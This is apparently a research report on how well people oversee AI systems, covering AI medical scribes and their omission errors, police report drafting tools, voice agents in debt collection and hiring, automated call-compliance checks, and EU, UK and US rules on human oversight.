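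Omissions are also common, though estimates of their share of errors vary widely. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two products in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors in that study and 54% of the other's. In their own audit, the share was 23.1%. Much of that gap could come from differences in how strictly the reviewers counted.

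Software that checks notes has the same difficulty with omissions, in a more extreme form. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, then gave each note to an LLM judge along with the transcript. Eight versions of the judge rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question to stress omissions helped little, because the note still contained no wrong statement for the judge to identify.

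Breaking the task up worked better. One method first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then looks for each one in the note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A second version, which did everything in one step, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. Either method would still miss most omissions, but when a flag names the missing fact, the clinician can recognize the omission instead of having to recall the fact unaided.

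Both methods performed poorly when a fact missing from one section of the note was mentioned in another. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the doctor's conclusion still refers to. A human reader could easily miss that gap too, since the note seems to cover the subject.

### Checking can use up the time saved

Hospitals buy scribes largely to save time, and two randomised trials have measured the savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla or their usual methods for two months. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those using DAX showed no clear saving.

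UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind that percentage. Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on the average note than before the trial, and the control group spent 18 seconds less, a difference of 23 seconds. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit. Both tools also seemed to ease burnout and workload, which may matter more to physicians than the time saved.

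Physicians in the trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild adverse event across the roughly 15,000 visits in which physicians used the scribes. That is a low number, but an error counts as an event only if someone notices and reports it.

At the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using an Abridge scribe in three randomly assigned groups. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that it saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day after they removed a few extreme values. The 7,966 notes scored for quality averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions. An LLM judge seems to have done the scoring. Such judges are poor at detecting missing facts, so the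 thoroughness score is weak evidence that the notes were complete.

The next table lists these results alongside less rigorous ones. The Stanford figure comes from *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, and the figure for five academic centres comes from the review that warned about older speech recognition.

| Setting | Type of evidence | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised trial | 23 seconds per note, over all visits |
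| UCLA, DAX | Randomised trial | No clear saving |
| Wisconsin | Randomised trial | About 20 minutes per eight-hour day |
| Five US academic centres | Comparison of adopters with other clinicians | 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours with patients |
| Stanford emergency department | Comparison of visits with and without a scribe | 73 seconds per visit |
| Melbourne emergency department | Calculation from word counts | 103 seconds per note |

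The drafts save a little time, but a thorough check would easily take longer than the time saved. Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed that doctors read 238 words a minute, so their estimate already includes the 45 seconds or so needed to read an average Melbourne draft of 180 words. But reading the draft alone won't reveal everything missing from it. If a ten-minute consultation contains about 1,500 words, reading its transcript would take more than six minutes, and listening to it would take ten.

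Even ordinary editing can be slow. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, while UCLA physicians without a scribe spent about four minutes on an entire note. The different settings prevent a direct comparison, but the figures suggest that clinicians in the trials saved time partly by checking less thoroughly than those in the simulation. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which physicians spent longer on notes with an AI scribe than with a human one.

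A clinician can't check everything, so it makes sense to focus on the details most likely to cause harm if wrong. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests starting with allergies and medication. These accounted for its largest group of errors, and a doctor can check them against memory or the patient's existing record in a few seconds.

### Police reports

For police, the time savings are less clear. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) reported a randomised trial of Draft One, with a plan registered in advance, among 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department. The tool did not make report writing faster. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Axon advertises a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that the tool cut writing time by 82%. *No Man's Hand* noted that nobody had tested such claims in an experiment at the time.

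One likely reason is the time that checking takes. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the deputy chief blamed the time officers spent reviewing the drafts. Techdirt adds that Manchester, the first department to test the tool, stopped using it in 2024. These decisions concern early versions, and better drafts need less correction, but an officer still has to read them.

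In a later experiment, which the ACLU discusses, 92 police supervisors rated the quality of 80 finished reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The supervisors were sergeants or above, with an average of about 22 years' experience approving reports. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy but found no overall difference in quality, and they approved both kinds equally often.

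This is some of the most relevant evidence on sign-off, because officers had already had the chance to correct the reports. If the AI-assisted reports really were less accurate, neither the officer's review nor the supervisor's approval made up for it. However, the difference is uncertain, because accuracy was one of six qualities the supervisors rated, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in at least one of them. The ACLU is more confident, and takes the results as a sign that experienced managers recognise AI reports as a step backwards.

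Hertfordshire police in England tried a tool that turns video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version wrote statements that were harder to read than officers' own and sometimes invented content. An invented detail in a witness statement could do particular damage, because a defence lawyer can use the mismatch with the recording to attack the victim's credibility.

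In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told local police that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI because it worried that officers would certify mistakes they hadn't noticed. An officer who unknowingly signs a false statement may later have to explain it under oath.

### Are people's own notes any better?

Although people mostly did better in the few measured comparisons, doctors and police officers also make mistakes when they write everything themselves, so a draft with errors might still lead to a better record.

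The broadest test used five simulated primary care visits. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote a note from the recording of each visit, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Some recordings included accents, background noise or people in masks. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. One clinician told TechTarget that an AI scribe wrongly recorded a patient as vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat.

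Fox and colleagues describe a study in which an AI scribe vendor tested its own product. Invented content appeared in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. The physicians' rate is high, and a strict definition of invented content may explain part of it. But the same definition applied to both sets of notes, so the difference still counts against the scribe, even though the vendor ran the study.

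Clinicians' own notes look much worse under a stricter standard. When Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 of them with their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones, and more than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. Clinicians leave some facts out deliberately, so many of these omissions may not be mistakes. These figures also can't be compared with the 31.3% for AI drafts, which came from a process designed to reject doubtful cases.

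AI-assisted notes did better on one narrow measure, how well they supported the diagnoses used for billing. In Wisconsin, professional coders rated 6,110 notes on this and gave those written with the scribe 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. That result is useful to a hospital's finance department but is weak evidence about whether the notes contain errors that could harm a patient.

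Most of these studies compare notes written by a person with raw drafts. A hospital needs to compare those notes with drafts that a clinician has corrected, which could be better than either. Apart from the police experiment and the billing scores, there is little evidence on finished documents.

### Safeguards for the signer

One way to discourage blind approval is to make the signer edit the draft, for instance by leaving blanks or refusing to accept it until some words have changed. But the ear, nose and throat specialists heavily edited drafts that had no reported errors, which suggests that edits show only that somebody opened the document, not that they checked it. A signer in a hurry can fill in the blanks and change a few phrases without reading the medication list. Leaving blanks for facts that the software can't reliably determine is more promising, because the blanks would replace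 the invented names and dates that Fox and colleagues found.

Planting a halved dose or a missing allergy in a draft tests whether signers catch the kind of mistake that could harm patients. An absurd sentence would only catch signers who don't read the draft at all. Raka and colleagues suggest that, after a simulated visit, trainees correct drafts with planted errors of increasing difficulty, then compare how well they thought they did with how many errors they found. They say this proposal still needs testing. In live work, the software would also have to remove any planted error that the signer missed, because the error could harm someone.

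Keeping the first draft makes oversight measurable, though it doesn't catch errors by itself. Akhlaghi and colleagues could count doctors' corrections only because they had the transcript, the draft and the final note. A hospital with the same three documents could compare a random sample of signed notes with their transcripts to estimate how many errors got through. For police reports, a kept draft would also let a court see which words came from the officer and which from the software.

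Hospitals need to repeat such checks because a vendor can change its scribe at any time without telling them. Afshar and Baumann tested their data on a rolling two-week basis for unexpected changes in how clinicians used the tool and how long they spent on notes. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that clinicians leave unedited. If that share rises, either the drafts have improved or clinicians have stopped reading them. A hospital can only tell which by checking some of the signed notes.

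## What does a person add in debt collection, hiring interviews and compliance calls?

At a lender in China, people collected more overdue debt than a voice agent did. When people took over from the agent after four days, they recovered most of what it had failed to collect. At a recruitment firm in the Philippines, a voice agent interviewed job applicants while people kept the hiring decision, and more applicants were hired than when people also did the interviews. These results come from large field experiments, which are rare in this area. But neither experiment measured how often the agent said something unlawful, which is what compliance staff most need to know.

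### Taking over on day six

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues studied an online lender with more than 2,000 human callers. Their data cover debts that fell overdue between April 2021 and December 2022, so the AI callers were much less capable than current voice agents.

The AI followed a script. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and asked for payment within two hours. Software then sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven types, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already. The AI could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. If it couldn't classify an answer, for instance because the borrower was shouting, it ended the call. Borrowers could easily tell that the voice was synthetic.

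Each month, the lender took a random tenth of its larger debts from borrowers who were late for the second time and split them into two groups. People called one group from the second day after the due date. The AI called the other group for four days, and people took over on day six. The table shows how far the AI-first group's repayments lagged behind, as a share of the amount overdue, with later payments discounted slightly.

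| Days after the due date | Who was calling the AI-first group | Gap in repayment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 |
| 5 | AI | 12 |
| 10 | People | 2 |
| 30 | People | 0.8 |
| 360 | People | 0.7 |

The takeover closed most of the gap within days, but a small part remained a year later. Borrowers in the AI-first group were also more likely to miss later payments. About 60% of borrowers called only by people missed their next payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI-first group.

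The lender permanently left the AI to collect nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding, while people were handling all larger debts by day six. In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues looked at debts just above and just below that line. Repayment on the AI-only debts was 9 percentage points lower after a month and about 5 points lower after a year. Most of the debts just above the line had also started with the AI, so this gap mainly reflects the value of having a person take over, though only for very small debts.

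The AI seems to have been worse at getting borrowers to commit to paying. In the first call each borrower answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine. This explanation fits a survey experiment, *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), which tested how 3,514 people in 11 European countries reacted to human and AI collectors. Participants felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. That is more pleasant for the borrower, but it may also make a promise easier to break.

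The reason the damage lasted is less clear. Borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced person, or at a weekend, also paid less at first but soon caught up, which suggests that contact with an AI does some particular harm. However, even the inexperienced callers collected far more than the AI did, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have caused the same lasting damage.

Improving the AI didn't help much overall. Upgrades in 2021 raised what it collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points, but human collectors then collected about 2 points less on day six, because the easier borrowers had already paid.

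Counting wages narrows the gap between AI and people. For the smallest debts, the difference was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. In the randomised groups, starting with the AI was still slightly less profitable after a year when larger debts were given more weight. These figures leave out the cost of developing the AI and of recruiting and managing the callers.

### What a late takeover can't repair

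The day-six rule worked even if nobody noticed that a call had gone wrong, because an unpaid debt shows up in the lender's accounts. Most of the errors that worry a clinic or a regulator don't show up in records this way. If the AI made an unlawful threat and the frightened borrower paid before day six, the lender would count the call as a success.

A delay also does less harm in debt collection than in healthcare. Four days with an ineffective caller reduced repayments to the lender by about 1%, while an agent that overlooks chest pain could lead to a patient's death in that time.

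Human callers didn't necessarily protect borrowers, either. Before April 2022, they were much more likely than the AI to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues. The lender then banned such calls in the first days, and the AI's shortfall by day four fell from 13.3 to 9.4 percentage points. Some of the human callers' advantage therefore probably came from embarrassing borrowers in front of people they knew, though the lender was also upgrading its AI around that time.

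The AI phoned people with very small debts almost twice a day for up to a year, and human callers phoned even more often in the first 25 days. Under US rules, which didn't apply to this lender, more than seven calls in seven days are presumed to be harassment. Choi and colleagues measured repayments, promises and missed payments, but not complaints or hardship, so their results don't show whether the AI or human callers treated vulnerable borrowers better.

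Newer agents that negotiate freely may need different supervision. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to concede more than human negotiators. A lender might therefore want a person to approve any payment plan that goes beyond a set limit.

### The machine asks and a person decides

People had a role in every case in the hiring experiment. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with a voice agent or a choice between the two.

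The agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores before deciding whether to make an offer. The table leaves out the applicants who could choose.

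| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still employed a month later. Only 15% of the firm's surveyed recruiters had predicted more offers, and 61% had thought the AI interviews would be worse.

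AI interviews led to more people starting the job than human interviews did, but about 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that, among people who started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for a month. In the paper it describes, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

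The agent's main advantage seems to have been thoroughness. It covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for recruiters. One reason is that recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, while the agent did so in about 7%. The agent therefore left more rejections to the person who reviewed the interview.

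Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas those who reviewed an AI interview had taken no part in it. Some of the effect could therefore come from having someone uninvolved judge the interview, rather than from the agent's questions. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants higher interview scores but relied less on these scores and more on the language test when they decided. That may have been a sensible precaution, since the test gave them evidence from outside the conversation.

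This experiment tests the effect of automating the conversation. Recruiters made the decision in every group, so the experiment can't show what their judgement added. That would have required a fourth group in which software also made the decision. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what human judgement adds, with a field experiment on software that assesses recorded interview answers.

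Recruiters might also have saved some interviews by taking over during the call. In 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript, the applicant refused to continue with a machine, and in another 7% the agent had a technical failure.

When applicants had the choice, 78% picked the agent over a human interviewer. In a survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey. The experiment also covers only one firm, one labour market and one type of job, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm.

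In an experiment in the Netherlands, people made all the collection calls, and either an algorithm or collection staff chose which borrowers to call. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the algorithm's choices led to higher repayment with fewer calls. The algorithm relied partly on collectors' notes about borrowers, so the people making the calls also supplied some of its information.

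### How compliance teams check recorded calls

Compliance staff look for forbidden statements and for required statements that are missing. In Thailand, for example, a debt collector must tell the debtor who the creditor is and how much is owed, but can't reveal the debt to anyone else who answers the phone.

According to *Beyond the Transcript* (Carey, 2026), a sponsored article, firms have traditionally either had people listen to a random sample of recordings or searched for words on a list. In its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes firms adding emojis and voice notes to such searches, and says that some are exploring AI to filter out false alerts. A word search can find swearing but can't easily establish whether the agent confirmed someone's identity before mentioning a debt.

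Language models can check the order of events as well as the words. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *INSURE-Dial*, tested this on calls in which a voice agent phoned US health insurers to ask whether they covered a patient's medicines. The check has four steps:

1. Speech recognition transcribes the recording.
2. A language model finds the passage for each item on a checklist, such as identifying the patient or asking about coverage.
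3. The model decides whether someone stated the required information, and whether the right person had asked for it first.
4. A human auditor can then go straight to the passage as evidence.

Finding the passages was harder than judging the items. On 50 real calls, the best of six small models marked 72.7% of the passages correctly, but it marked every passage correctly in only 4% of the calls. When given the correct passages, it judged about 93% of the items correctly.

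The method would probably work better in practice than the 4% suggests. For most items, a passage that started or ended one turn too early counted as wrong, but a human auditor could read the next line. A more serious weakness is that the audit relied on Whisper transcripts that the researchers only spot-checked, so a misheard drug name could mislead the auditor too.

### How many alerts are false?

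Published false-alert rates for recorded calls are hard to find. The closest figures from finance are for text messages. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reports that one large institution scans about 5.5 million messages a day and gets alerts on 0.1% of them, or about 5,500 a day. The publication also says that alerts at such firms rarely turn out to be violations. Vendors advertise large reductions in false alerts, but in RegTech Analyst's *The truth about AI false positive reduction*, an engineer at one of these vendors advises caution about such claims.

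The Chinese debt study gives a rough idea of how reliably software can label calls. A research assistant read 200 transcripts without knowing how the AI had labelled them. The research assistant found no promise to pay in 16 of the 100 calls where the AI had recorded one, and found a promise in five of the 100 where the AI had recorded none.

Promises occurred in about 40% of the calls. If software were equally accurate at detecting an unlawful statement that occurred in one call in 100, only about 7% of its alerts would be right. That share is even lower than for the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen, and both are low because the event being detected is rare.

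Automated checks of voice agents can also be too strict. *VAmoS Part Deux* rechecked 116 questionable verdicts and found that the software had wrongly failed the agent in 43 of these calls and wrongly passed it in one. Many of the false failures came from faulty records of when the caller had interrupted, which a reviewer with only the transcript couldn't have detected. LLM judges had a similar problem when they scored the safety of telecom calls.

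The Chinese lender also used software to check its human callers. Callers could keep a case longer if the borrower promised to pay, so they had a reason to record promises that borrowers hadn't made. An AI flagged suspicious entries, and human examiners checked them before the lender deducted 300 yuan, about 6% of a typical month's salary, from the caller's pay. Human review is a sensible precaution when a mistaken flag could cost someone that much.

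### When a call to an insurer gets stuck

Callers often wait more than 50 minutes to speak to a US health insurer, according to Kulkarni and colleagues. A voice agent could do the waiting and bring in a member of staff only if it got stuck.

The agent would probably need help fairly often. In the 50 real calls, the insurer found the patient's record in only 23 and confirmed active coverage in 14. These shares may not be typical, because the researchers chose calls with a range of outcomes. Some of the other patients may not have been insured, which a person can't fix. But if the insurer couldn't find a record because of a misheard membership number, someone with the patient's file could read out the right one.

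The handoff has to be quick, because the insurer's representative may hang up and calling back could mean another long wait. The person taking over also needs to know which details the agent has given and whether the representative heard them correctly. Kulkarni and colleagues scored transcripts after the calls ended, so their results don't show how often a person taking over would keep a call from failing.

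### Approving every sentence in advance

A creditor can also have people do most of the checking before any call. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai debt-collection agent that only chooses sentences from a list the creditor has approved. Software fills in details such as the amount owed. One typical list had 57 entries, few enough for a compliance officer to read them all.

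Limiting the agent to approved sentences prevents it from inventing a threat, but it can still use a sentence at the wrong moment. If the agent asked for the debtor by name and speech recognition transcribed a stranger's "no" as "yes", the agent would reveal the debt to the stranger.

A small language model passed 15 of 43 simulated call scenarios before the researchers trained it to follow procedures, and 40 afterwards. The three remaining failures involved missed tool calls or wrongly recorded outcomes, and the agent broke none of the rules that the software could check. But in the most complex procedure, the software could check only 8 of the 35 rules. The other 27 were written instructions that the model might not follow.

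The rulebook can also be wrong. The researchers used the same rulebook to instruct the agent and to generate its tests. An audit found 11 defects in it, and the tests couldn't detect three of them, because an agent that followed a faulty rule would pass. A person therefore has to compare the rulebook with the law.

People can approve bad sentences too. When someone said they weren't the borrower and had never borrowed from the company, the Chinese lender's script had the AI tell them that their number "is related to one of our delinquent borrowers". This didn't name the borrower, but the person who answered might well have guessed who it was.

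### One person on several calls

The closest regulatory precedent for supervising voice agents comes from "soundboard" telemarketing, an older technology in which a person listens to the call and responds by playing recorded clips. In 2009, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said its robocall restrictions didn't apply to these calls because they allowed a two-way conversation.

The FTC then received a growing number of complaints. JD Supra reports that the clips often didn't fit what consumers had said, and that the people running the calls handled more than one at a time and didn't step in. In 2016, FTC staff reversed their position. They contrasted an agent who "listens to every word spoken by the call recipient" with agents who conduct several conversations at once, according to the National Law Review. They considered the first kind of call almost the same as an ordinary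 conversation, and the second a robocall.

The industry challenged the change in *Soundboard Association v. United States Federal Trade Commission* (2017) but lost in the district court, and an appeals court dismissed the case in 2018. The dispute was about which calls count as robocalls, so it didn't set a standard for supervising AI. But it shows how a firm that saves money by giving each overseer more calls can leave them without the attention to notice that a reply makes no sense.

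### Does supervision reduce rule-breaking?

No published study seems to compare how often voice agents break the rules with and without human supervision. The table shows what the main studies measured instead.

| Study | What people did | What it measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Took over on day six | Repayments, promises, later missed payments, wages | Unlawful statements, harm to vulnerable borrowers |
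| Jabarian and Henkel | Decided after every interview | Offers, job starts, retention, applicants' ratings | Whether recruiters caught the agent's mistakes |
| Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues | Approved sentences in advance | Rule-following in simulated calls | Calls with real debtors |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Checked the reference answers for recorded calls | Accuracy of automated audits | Whether audits reduce violations |

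A collections firm could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning some of the agent's calls to live monitoring, then having reviewers who don't know which calls were monitored check recordings from both groups. The reviewers would need to check about 4,700 calls in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in violations from 1% of calls to 0.5%. A large lender should have enough calls for this, since the Chinese lender handled more than 22 million overdue debts in under two years.

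## What do laws require of the human overseer?

Laws in the European Union, the UK and some American states require organisations to give a person the knowledge and power to correct an AI system, but rarely require proof that this person catches its mistakes. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its oversight duties won't apply to emergency dispatch software until December 2027 at the earliest.

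### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that put a system in that class. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the most relevant entry, which covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for them, and systems for emergency patient triage.

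A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and, in the last row, from its *Essential Services* page.

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to a 112 call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes | It helps to classify the call |
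| Picks out life-threatening calls in the queue before anyone answers | Yes | It classifies the calls |
| Transcribes a poor line and identifies keywords | No | It doesn't evaluate the call |
| Books medical appointments | No | The task doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies |
| Transcribes and summarises an interview about public benefits | Exempt, on conditions | The case handler was present and can check the summary |

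The first row closely describes the Copenhagen software. The last row assumes that people can correct a summary of a conversation they took part in, but hardly anyone has measured how many errors remain after they check it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines won't bind anyone even when final.

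Voice agents on non-emergency police lines are harder to classify. The Act doesn't define an emergency call, and the Commission suggests looking to telecoms law, which refers to people seeking emergency relief. Most callers to these lines aren't seeking emergency relief, but an agent that decides which of them to transfer as emergencies is arguably classifying emergency calls. The list covers evaluating job applicants but not phoning debtors. The Commission counts a tool that gives applicants risk scores as evaluating them, even if a person formally reviews the results.

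A phone agent like Dora might instead be high-risk as a medical device, if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. That would give its maker a later deadline.

### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

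Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A public dispatch centre that installs a tool in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting the oversight requirements.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

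Some weaker duties already apply. Employers must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of the AI they work with, though the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. Makers of AI systems that talk to people must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these transparency duties.

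### Five duties in one emergency call

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

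Suppose an ambulance service uses a tool that transcribes 112 calls and shows the dispatcher an urgency rating. A woman says her father has collapsed and is "breathing funny". The tool transcribes this as "breathing fine" and rates the call as low priority.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies. Training can cover the known limits, such as calls with a language barrier. Monitoring is much harder for a single dispatcher. In a service with Copenhagen's call volume and 50 dispatchers, each would take about 22 cardiac arrest calls in 16 months. If an update cut the tool's sensitivity from 85% to 70%, each dispatcher would encounter about three extra misses in that time and might well attribute them to chance. The whole service would have about 167 extra misses, so someone who analyses all the calls would be far more likely to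 notice the change.

The system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This awareness is easy to teach but may not protect them. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. In the invented call, the service could hide the rating until the dispatcher had entered their own, but this would also delay correct ratings.

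Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A "low priority" rating alone gives the dispatcher little to interpret. If the screen also showed the phrase behind the rating, a dispatcher who had heard "breathing funny" could notice the mistake at a glance, though a supervisor following the call only as text could not.

Overseers must be allowed to disregard or reverse the output, which a dispatcher can do by choosing a higher priority. But EDPS warns that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The power to override also doesn't help the woman if the tool ranks calls before anyone answers, because nobody can correct the rating of a call that nobody has heard. She then waits behind callers whose problems the software rated as more serious.

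Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system, for example with a stop button, and the system must halt in a safe state. This is easy with a tool that only listens, because the dispatcher carries on with the call. When a voice agent stops, the caller is left in silence unless a person is free to take over. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, lists stopping in an unsafe state as a failure and recommends defining a safe state and testing that the system can reach it. For an emergency line, that means keeping enough staff available to take over the agent's calls.

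A dispatcher also has other work to do during the call. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that overseers should have a maximum workload per shift and should do nothing else while they oversee a system. A dispatcher can't do only oversight while explaining chest compressions to a frightened caller. The service could pay a second person to oversee the system instead.

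### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that "solely" means without meaningful and active human participation. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the rule the same way in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

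An organisation can't avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions by having someone click "approve" on everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

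The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. Tighter limits remain for significant decisions that use health data, so the change may make little difference to phone agents that handle patient calls. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

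The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement in automated decisions. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the person involved must have suitable training and understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and occasional spot checks aren't enough.

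If a phone agent proposes to discharge a patient, a clinician's sign-off could therefore count as meaningful involvement, but sampled review after the discharge could not. This makes sense because the patient needs the correction in time. But a clinician who reads a fluent, wrong transcript before the discharge might satisfy the rule with almost no chance of noticing the error. A reviewer who plays the recording a day later might catch it, even though that review could not count. A clinic that wants to catch misheard answers may need both the sign-off and the later review of recordings.

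The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations differ in how they apply the requirement for meaningful human involvement.

### American rules for reports and calls

The United States has no single equivalent of Article 14. State laws and bills impose narrower duties on particular uses, and the table shows the main duties in six of these laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Disclose AI | Offer a person | Keep records | Have a person check or decide |
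|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 524, police reports | Yes | | First draft and audit trail | Officer signs that the facts are correct |
| Utah SB 180, police reports | Yes | | | Officer certifies that they checked for accuracy |
| California AB 3030, clinical messages to patients | Yes, unless a licensed professional reviewed the message | Instructions for reaching one | | Optional |
| California SB 1120, health insurance | | | | Qualified clinician decides on denials based on medical necessity |
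| Illinois HB 1806, therapy | | | | Licensed professional makes therapeutic decisions |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Yes | Transfer on request | | |

These duties protect people in different ways. In the clinic's call, the patient taking fifty milligrams could learn at the start that the caller was an AI system and still believe its false reassurance. An offer to speak to a nurse would help only if the patient suspected a problem. A recording would let a reviewer find the error later. Only a person who had heard the patient and was required to check the dose before the agent replied could prevent the false reassurance.

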